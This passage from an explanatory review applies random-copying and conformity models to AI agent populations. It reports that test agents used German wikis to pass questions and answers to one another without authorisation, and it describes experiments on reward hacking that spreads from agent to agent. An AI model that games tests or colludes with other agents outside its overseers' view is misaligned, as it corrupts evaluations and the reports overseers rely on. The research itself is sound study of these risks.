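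Agents on Moltbook also rarely talk back and forth. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that most of Moltbook's comment network runs in one direction, unlike Reddit's. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, only 3.3 per cent of links between commenters and authors were reciprocated, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human sites. This doesn't rule out contagion, because a post can influence an agent that never answers it. But it does make norms that agents would have to work out in conversation less likely.

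## Random copying: what spreads among agents

Some topics and phrases on a site like Moltbook become far more common than others, possibly because agents found them useful or appealing. Researchers who study human culture test such explanations against random copying, a null model in which individuals copy one another without preferring any variant.

### A hundred agents with no preferences

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, took the random-copying model from population genetics. Each of N agents uses one variant of something, such as a name, and all of them choose again at every step. With probability μ, an agent invents a new variant. Otherwise it copies the variant that a randomly picked agent used in the previous step, so a variant used by 30 per cent of agents has a 30 per cent chance of being the one it copies.

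Suppose there are 100 agents and μ is 0.01, which gives one invention per step on average. If 30 agents use a variant now, the expected number at the next step is 29.7, with a standard deviation of 4.6. These chance gains and losses accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's shares. Most inventions soon vanish, but a few spread through much of the population.

Let F be the probability that two randomly chosen agents use the same variant. For this to happen, neither can have just invented one, and they must have copied either the same agent or two agents that already shared a variant:

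F = (1 − μ)² × [ 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F ]

When μ is small and N is large, the solution is close to

F = 1 / (1 + 2Nμ) = 1 / (1 + 2 × 100 × 0.01) = 1/3

Two agents therefore share a variant about one time in three, although no variant is better than another. Only the product Nμ matters, so 1,000 agents with an invention rate of 0.001 would agree just as often.

### Detecting conformity

Random copying also predicts how many variants will be rare and how many common. Bentley and colleagues counted first names in the 1990 US census, motifs on 400 years of prehistoric German pottery, and citations of patents. The distributions of names and motifs resembled those in simulations of random copying. Patent citations fitted less well, perhaps because the rules oblige applicants to cite relevant earlier work. Random copying therefore only partly explains the highly cited patents that Buchanan and colleagues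 had compared with a weaker baseline.

The best-studied departure from random copying is conformity, which in this field means copying the majority more often than its share would predict. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives a formula for two variants, where x is the share of variant A:

P(A) = xᶠ / ( xᶠ + (1 − x)ᶠ )

If 60 per cent of agents use A and f is 1, a newcomer chooses A 60 per cent of the time, which is random copying. With f = 2, the newcomer chooses A 69 per cent of the time, which is conformity. With f = 0.5, it chooses A 55 per cent of the time, which is anti-conformity even though A is still the more likely choice. Conformity therefore means choosing the majority variant more often than its share of the population. Even weak conformity, with f = 1.1, eventually leads the whole population to the variant that was most common at the start.

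Conformity should slow turnover, the rate at which variants enter and leave a chart of the most popular ones. Evans and Giometto (2011), in *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, count both entries and exits, so a top three that changes from A, B, C to A, B, D has a turnover of 2. Bentley and others proposed that under random copying, the turnover of a top-y chart is about 2y√μ. With μ = 0.01, a top ten would have a turnover of 2 per step, and a much lower figure would suggest conformity. The formula that Evans and Giometto fitted to their simulations gives 1.9 for 1,000 agents. But Bentley's rule fails when individuals choose one at a time instead of all at once, so it is unreliable for websites where agents keep arriving.

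Slatkin's exact test needs only a single snapshot. It takes the number of agents and the number of variants as given, and asks whether random copying would have divided the agents among the variants so unevenly, or so evenly. Six agents can divide among three variants in three ways:

| Agents using each variant | Probability under random copying | Tail probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 40.0% | 1.00 |
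| 3, 2, 1 | 53.3% | 0.60 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6.7% | 0.07 |

The tail probability is the chance of a division at least as even as the observed one. A value near 1 suggests conformity, and a value near 0 suggests anti-conformity. Six agents are too few for a real test, because the most uneven division always gives a value of 1.

Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, applied the test to the names of 265 popes, who used 81 different names. They tested the list as it stood after each pope from the 44th onwards. The results fitted random copying 83 times and indicated conformity 139 times. But early popes kept their birth names, so conformity in the early list can't reflect popes' choices. They also tested 200-year windows with all earlier names held fixed, and found anti-conformity in most windows ending between 1223 and 1256. Popes of that era often revived rare names, and 13 of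 the 17 popes from 1046 to 1144 were the second of their name.

In the most recent windows, the names fit random copying, although popes choose them with care. Leo XIV, for instance, chose his because he wanted to follow Leo XIII's path. A good fit therefore doesn't show that anyone chose thoughtlessly. Each pope may have had a good reason, but those reasons did not favour the same names consistently enough for the test to detect.

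### Agents on a German wiki

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Each agent had to answer five or six timed questions using figures from public statistics sites. The agents discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis, and between 24 May and 22 June 2026 they used these wikis to pass questions and answers to other agents with the same task. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026).

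Four independent researchers published the wikis' edit history. Without the human accounts, it contains 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. De Marzo and colleagues focused on the 1,201 usernames that had edited at least one page about a test question, which excluded hundreds that only posted links. Their conclusions did not change when they included everyone.

The wikis suit a study of copying because newcomers had few places to look. An agent remembered nothing from earlier runs, and the only list of pages was a feed of recent edits, so the team could reconstruct the page and feed available to an agent before each edit. They built a copying model for each of three choices: where an agent wrote, what it called itself and how it worded its message.

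| Choice | Rule in the model | How the team set the parameters | Model compared with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Create a page with probability 0.26, or pick one of the last 100 lines in the feed | Observed rate of page creation | 0.5% of pages attract at least 40 usernames, compared with 0.7% |
| Name | Use three pieces, each invented with probability 0.07 or copied from the last 30 names | Matched to the number of different pieces and the count of the commonest | 477 names contain the commonest piece, compared with 432 |
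| Wording | Copy a form in proportion to its share on the page, with some errors | Two error rates fitted for each of 17 conventions | Agreement is 0.15 higher within pages than between them, compared with 0.19 |

In the record, a page with a fifth of the recent lines in the feed attracted about a fifth of the agents that joined an existing page. De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether agents preferred pages that had been popular for longer. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, those with ten lines in the feed were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. Among pages with similar numbers of lines in the feed, a few earlier writers roughly doubled a page's chance of being chosen, but fifty raised it no further. These results count against accumulated popularity as the main cause of the agents' choices.

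Agents made their names from pieces such as Open, AI, Research and Scout, and newcomers used a piece about as often as it appeared in the last 30 names. The 30 names before those had much less influence, with a coefficient of 0.19 compared with 0.83 for the last 30. The model of names fits well, but part of the fit is automatic. With 1,201 names of three pieces each and a 7 per cent invention rate, the model produces about 252 different pieces, close to the 256 in the record, so only the rest of the distribution tests it.

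For wording, the team studied pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. If ρ is the share of form A on the page, an agent writes A with probability

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the reverse. The sum of the two error rates averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits of capitalisation, number format and style. Agents therefore copied new terms closely but often kept to the model's usual style. When the majority on the page and in recent edits elsewhere disagreed, they followed the page 72 per cent of the time. In later edits, the page's choice of near-synonyms also prevailed over the agent's own earlier choice 77 per cent of the time, but for the other conventions it did so only about half the time.

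### Was it copying?

All three models assume that agents responded to what they could see, but a shared task could produce some of the same patterns. Suppose a fifth of the agents active one evening have a question about OECD statistics and therefore write on the OECD page. That page would fill about a fifth of the feed and attract about a fifth of newcomers, even if none of them had looked at the feed. Its past popularity wouldn't matter either, because new agents would have no reason to visit once the task ended. De Marzo and colleagues' page model ignores what pages are about, so it can't rule out this explanation.

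The evidence from names has a different weakness, because the fits pool eight name pieces. If 40 per cent of agents always used Research and 5 per cent always used Scout, without seeing other names, then recent names would contain these pieces in the same proportions. Both pieces would then lie on the line that random copying predicts. Fixed habits can't explain why the last 30 names predict so much better than the 30 before them, but a change in the agents' tasks or prompts could. Prompts probably supplied some pieces directly. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, found that the test had attached a random calendar marker to each run, and many names included a date.

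Wording provides the best evidence of copying, since agents running at the same time used different forms on different pages. But some agents may have been copying themselves. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could change its username and then count as a newcomer, but argue that this can only weaken the effects they measured. It could also strengthen them, because an agent that returned to the same page under a new name and kept its old wording would look like a newcomer copying someone else.

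The edit history doesn't record what agents read, but Lütje obtained the wiki's log of page requests. Of 1,140 usernames involved in coordination, 1,034 had requested pages before writing. Lütje looked at newcomers whose first page contained none of the markers that agents used to coordinate. Among those that used a marker anyway, 40.2 per cent had requested another page containing one, compared with 31.7 per cent of those that didn't use a marker. Lütje first interpreted this difference as transmission but withdrew the claim, partly because agents that are more inclined to coordinate may also visit more of these pages.

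### Copying is interaction

If random copying does explain the wiki, the agents were not acting independently, because an agent that copies "#4" from the page has been influenced by another agent. A good fit to the random-copying model counts against "#4" having spread because it was better, but the agents' conventions could still be thoroughly collective.

The evidence that merit doesn't affect what spreads is also limited to choices where merit hardly matters, such as whether an agent writes "R4" or "#4", or calls itself Scout or Helper. De Marzo and colleagues did not test whether agents copied correct answers more often than wrong ones, or useful workarounds more often than useless ones. Their title refers to the agents' collective behaviour in general, but their models don't explain why agents began helping one another.

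A null model can also fail because of how a researcher builds it. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different usernames, then repeated the count after shuffling the usernames. The first version of the test kept only pairs from different usernames before shuffling, so the original count included all 2,286,667 pairs and no shuffle could produce more. The p-value was 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give.

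After Murtuza corrected the mistake, 88.55 per cent of pairs came from different usernames, significantly lower than in the shuffled records. An agent tended to edit the same page several times in a row. Agents were still communicating, since 31.6 per cent of edits contained terms such as "relay" and "cohort" that they used to pass on information. Murtuza's test depends on who edits a page and when, so it would give the same result whether agents copied every word on the page or none.

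### Different processes, same distribution

The simplest alternative to copying is that each agent picked its name independently, with fixed probabilities equal to the frequencies found on the wiki. A single snapshot would look the same either way, apart from sampling error. Over time, however, random copying would make the names' shares drift, while independent choice would keep them nearly constant. Separate populations would also have the same favourites if agents chose independently, but often different ones if they copied.

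Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, show that researchers can learn much more from change over time. They simulated populations in which people acquired variants only from their parents, or also from others of their own age. When variants changed quickly, the levels of diversity under the two processes overlapped by 84 per cent, but the average times that a variant stayed the most common did not overlap. Kandler and colleagues recommend using such data to rule out processes rather than to identify a single one, because several usually remain possible. De Marzo and colleagues report that about two entries in the list of the five most common name pieces changed each day, but they compared their model only with the overall frequencies.

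Other processes can look like conformity. Researchers often look for an S-shaped curve, in which the chance of copying a variant is below its share when it is rare and above its share when it is common. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated ten ways of learning and found that two without conformity also produced data that fitted an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. In one, individuals preferred one of the variants. In the other, everyone copied at random from the same five members of a population of 100. Five individuals are more likely than 100 to be nearly unanimous by chance, so the majority variant tends to have a larger share among the five than in the whole population. The same could happen on a wiki if agents copied from one page and the researcher measured shares across the whole site.

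### Experiments with individual agents

To separate these processes, researchers would need to control what each agent sees. They could give new agents the same task, randomly vary the share of "#4" on the page each agent sees, and record what each one writes. Random assignment would break the link between an agent's task and the wording on its page. The table gives the calculated chance that an agent writes "#4" under four simple rules.

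| Rule | Page has 20% "#4" | Page has 50% "#4" | Page has 80% "#4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prior of 30%, no copying | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Random copying | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Conformity with f = 2 | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| Copying, with a preference that doubles the odds of "#4" | 33% | 67% | 89% |

Agents may prefer one form only because their model already tends to write it. To test whether they prefer it for its usefulness, researchers would also have to vary which form helps agents answer the questions. They could then plant a form on a page and track whether agents that arrive later copy it, which would test De Marzo and colleagues' warning that whoever writes first can steer such a population.

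Such experiments could still miss a very slight preference, which, as in the naming game, can decide the outcome in a large population. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had GPT-4o agents name an object in pairs, without any reward for agreeing. When they chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied between runs with 8 agents, but with 800 it was consistently "Cat". In Tanaka's model, a listener moves a fraction α of the way towards each name it hears, and a small bias h multiplies the odds of saying one name by eʰ. If speakers say one name at a time, that name wins with a probability of about

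1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

With h = 0.02, an undecided agent says the favoured name 50.5 per cent of the time. If α is 0.2, that name wins about 69 per cent of runs with 8 agents and nearly all runs with 800. The choice between two names can therefore look like random copying in a small population and like selection in a large one, even though the agents are the same.

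## Cheating that spreads between agents

A researcher who controls what each agent sees can test directly whether agents copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means gaining a task's score without doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six models and wrote down each experiment's design, sample size and predictions before running it.

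### Problems with a faulty test

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for checking its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them. An agent could follow the rules by solving the problem and failing the faulty test, or by giving up and reporting the fault. It cheated if it broke them to make the faulty test pass.

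In the team conditions, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. Most records labelled each submission as accepted or rejected, and agents were told that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. In several experiments, Vaid replaced live teammates with a planted record that contained code from an agent that had cheated in an earlier experiment, and changed one feature of the record in each condition. Most experiments had 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems.

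A program flagged submissions as likely cheating. Language models that did not know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others. In the first experiment, 78 per cent of the flags were correct. Vaid revised the program, and in the next six experiments more than 99 per cent were correct.

The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it played. There were about 12,400 distinct agents. Roughly four fifths of the 20,111 ran on one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

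### Exposed and unexposed agents

| Exposed agents | Share that cheated | Comparison agents | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | First round of teamwork, with an empty record | 33% |
| Had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% | Had seen an empty record on an earlier problem | 32% |
| Had a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 | 44% | Had no cheating neighbour | 2% |
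| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% | None | Not applicable |

The 94 per cent in the first row is about 61 points higher than the rate among team agents who had no one to copy. A third of those agents cheated once they had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rise is still very large, but it is smaller than it would be if measured against agents working alone, who rarely cheated. The choice of baseline mattered in the same way when Zheng and colleagues compared conversation with solitary writing. Vaid also compared 68 single agents given only the sentence about acceptance with 68 team agents shown an empty record, to separate the effect of the sentence from that of being in a team.

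The comparison groups in the table range from 2 to 33 per cent, so the problem or the set-up must have made a large difference even when agents had no example to copy.

### Why the researcher has to assign the exposure

In the experiment with live teams, an agent saw a cheat only if a teammate had cheated. Agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, and teammates had the same problem, so the agent might have cheated even without seeing the cheat.

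In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate this difficulty with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if people form ties based on unrecorded traits, researchers cannot in general separate influence from similarity using only data on who knows whom and who did what. They also need strong extra assumptions or a record of the relevant traits.

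Mistaking similarity for contagion can cause a large error. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes a study of a social media app in which similarity between friends could explain at least half of the adoptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate problem from similarity, since people who know each other are often exposed to the same things. Linked agents may likewise run on the same model, work on the same task or receive the same prompt.

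Suppose agents work in pairs, and both members of a pair have the same task. In 8 per cent of pairs, the task has no honest solution. Agents with such a task cheat 44 per cent of the time, whatever their partner does, and no other agent ever cheats. Among agents whose partner cheated, 44 per cent cheat. Among all the others, the share is

(0.08 × 0.44 × 0.56) / (1 − 0.08 × 0.44) ≈ 0.02

These are the same percentages that Vaid found in the networks, but no agent in this example influences another.

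The planted records rule out this explanation. Within an experiment, each condition used the same problems equally often, and the agents were fresh copies of the same model. Vaid decided which agents saw the cheat, so no trait or task could have led some agents both to see it and to cheat. Any difference between conditions must therefore come from the record or from chance. With 84 independent agents, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about 11 points, and nearly every agent copied a planted cheat labelled as accepted, far more than chance could explain. By contrast, the AI evaluation organisation METR documented about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicating without authorisation in July 2026, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but there was no matched population without that communication to compare them with.

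Vaid's networks provide weaker evidence than the planted records do. Vaid placed one cheater in each network. In the clustered networks, each agent had six neighbours on a 16-by-16 grid whose edges joined. The agents all ran on one model and Vaid chose their neighbours, so similar agents could not have sought one another out. But after the first round, the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. If cheating was more tempting in some networks than in others, or became more common in later rounds for some other reason, agents with cheating neighbours would have cheated more often even without copying them.

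The experiment also had few networks. Its 2,292 agents, in four rounds, were enough for about nine, and these differed in layout and in whether honest agents posted warnings. Because the agents in a network interact, each network counts as one observation, so the experiment provides about nine observations rather than thousands. Influence is still the most likely reason for most of the gap between 44 and 2 per cent, mainly because the planted records had already shown that a single agent copies what it sees.

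### What the labels changed

Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. If the agents had copied at random, they would have copied both kinds equally often, so the label made some difference, but less than one might expect.

One possible reason is that agents could run the visible tests themselves. An agent that ran them on the rejected code would have seen it pass, contradicting the label. Copying would then show only that the agent gave more weight to the test result than to the label. A more explicit correction worked better. Fewer agents copied the cheat when Vaid added a line to an accepted record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

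In another experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the labels. It rejected nearly every cheat, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat also cheated. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection gives only partial protection, but describes no comparison group that saw an empty record. Without one, the figure doesn't show how much of the cheating came from seeing the rejected example. A similar share, 33 per cent, cheated in the first round of teamwork with nothing to copy, though the set-ups differed and the rates aren't strictly comparable. The planted records labelled as rejected are better evidence that agents copy rejected work.

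Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating when the record had no labels, but largely failed once the cheat was labelled there as accepted.

### Is a peer necessary?

In the experiments on opinions, agents shifted about as much in response to an impersonal number as to a neighbour's opinion. A cheat might similarly spread even if it isn't attributed to a teammate.

Vaid tested this in part. In the first experiment, some single agents saw a working cheat as a piece of code with no author, and others saw it as a teammate's accepted submission, with 180 agents in each condition. The conditions differed in acceptance as well as authorship, since only the teammate's code had been accepted. A later experiment kept the acceptance and described the cheat as either a teammate's work or the agent's own earlier attempt. The second description removes the peer, but an agent may tend to continue what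 it seems to have done before. Vaid lists no condition with an accepted cheat that has no author, which would be the closest equivalent of an impersonal note.

Vaid describes the spread of cheating as a problem of social influence. But in the study's main results, the cheat always came from a teammate or neighbour, so those results can't show whether it had to come from a peer to spread.

Studies of factual questions suggest it often isn't. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open models answer questions, then showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

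| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Attributing the answer to ordinary people did not make it more persuasive than leaving it unattributed. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when one agent passed an answer to another that had its own evidence. The receiving agent abandoned correct answers about equally often whether the message was labelled as a teammate's work, labelled as the output of an unverified tool, or left unlabelled, although some of these comparisons were too small to rule out a difference. The message itself did have an effect. A control group had the same number of attempts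 but received no message, and on a set of database problems GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers with the message and 2 without it.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested rule-breaking rather than the adoption of wrong answers, using twelve models as purchasing assistants. Suppliers without an environmental certificate were much cheaper, but a regulation covered purchases from them. Telling the assistants that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two of the models. That message contained a peer's example but no new way of doing the task, whereas Vaid's agents saw code they could reuse. The code's usefulness may therefore matter more than whether a teammate wrote it.

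To test whether the source matters, a researcher could show agents the same code with the same acceptance label, attributed to a teammate in one condition and to nobody in the other. Equal rates of cheating would mean that agents respond to the code and its label rather than to the teammate. Cheating could still spread through a population, because one agent's submission would give the next agent the same information.

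### When the example is gone

Vaid also tested whether the effect carries over to new tasks. Agents solved one problem with either an accepted cheat in view or an empty record, then a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The first group could not simply have reused the cheat's code, because it was for a different problem.

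This doesn't show that cheating continues once the example is gone. In the experiment that kept both problems in one conversation, with 84 conversations per condition, the agent could still see its own solution to the first problem while working on the second. An agent that had cheated once could have been following its own example rather than its teammate's. Vaid therefore ran another version, with 168 agents per condition, in which a fresh agent tackled the second problem with only the first agent's notes. The fresh agent could still pick up a method or an attitude to the rules from those notes. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a model's training data.

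A cheat can outlast the agent that introduced it if other agents keep copying it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models in a way that led them to cheat an automated evaluator. They then gave other models three to ten of the trained models' passing solutions to different problems, as references for writing their own code. The table shows how often some of these other models cheated in the same way when their references came from one of the trained models.

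| Model that received the references | 3 references | 5 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The trained agents had gone through two stages of training. References from agents that had gone through only one led to almost no cheating, so the effect depended on what the references contained. GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied the cheat, unlike the OpenAI model in most of Vaid's experiments. The models were different, but so were the tasks. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass every test, while the agents here could pass by solving the problem.

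Hu and colleagues next arranged agents in chains. Only the first agent received references from the trained source, and each later agent received the previous agent's passing solutions. On the full set of problems, cheating generally became less common along the chain as honest solutions diluted it. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains and became more common in some of the chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

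A short calculation shows why difficulty matters. Let x be the share of cheats among passing solutions, k the number of references each agent sees, θ₁ the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and u₀ the probability that it succeeds honestly when it sees none. If cheats are rare, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx. The next agent's share of cheats is then about kxθ₁/u₀, so each step multiplies the share by

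R = kθ₁ / u₀

With five references and θ₁ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 on problems that agents solve 80 per cent of the time, so cheating dies out. On problems they solve only 25 per cent of the time, R is 2, so cheating doubles at each step until it is no longer rare.

Even after the source had left these chains, its example remained, because each agent still saw copies made by the one before. Testing whether the habit survives without an example would require removing every copy and any notes that describe the habit. As a first step, Vaid proposes deleting rejected cheats from the shared record and seeing whether the spread stops.
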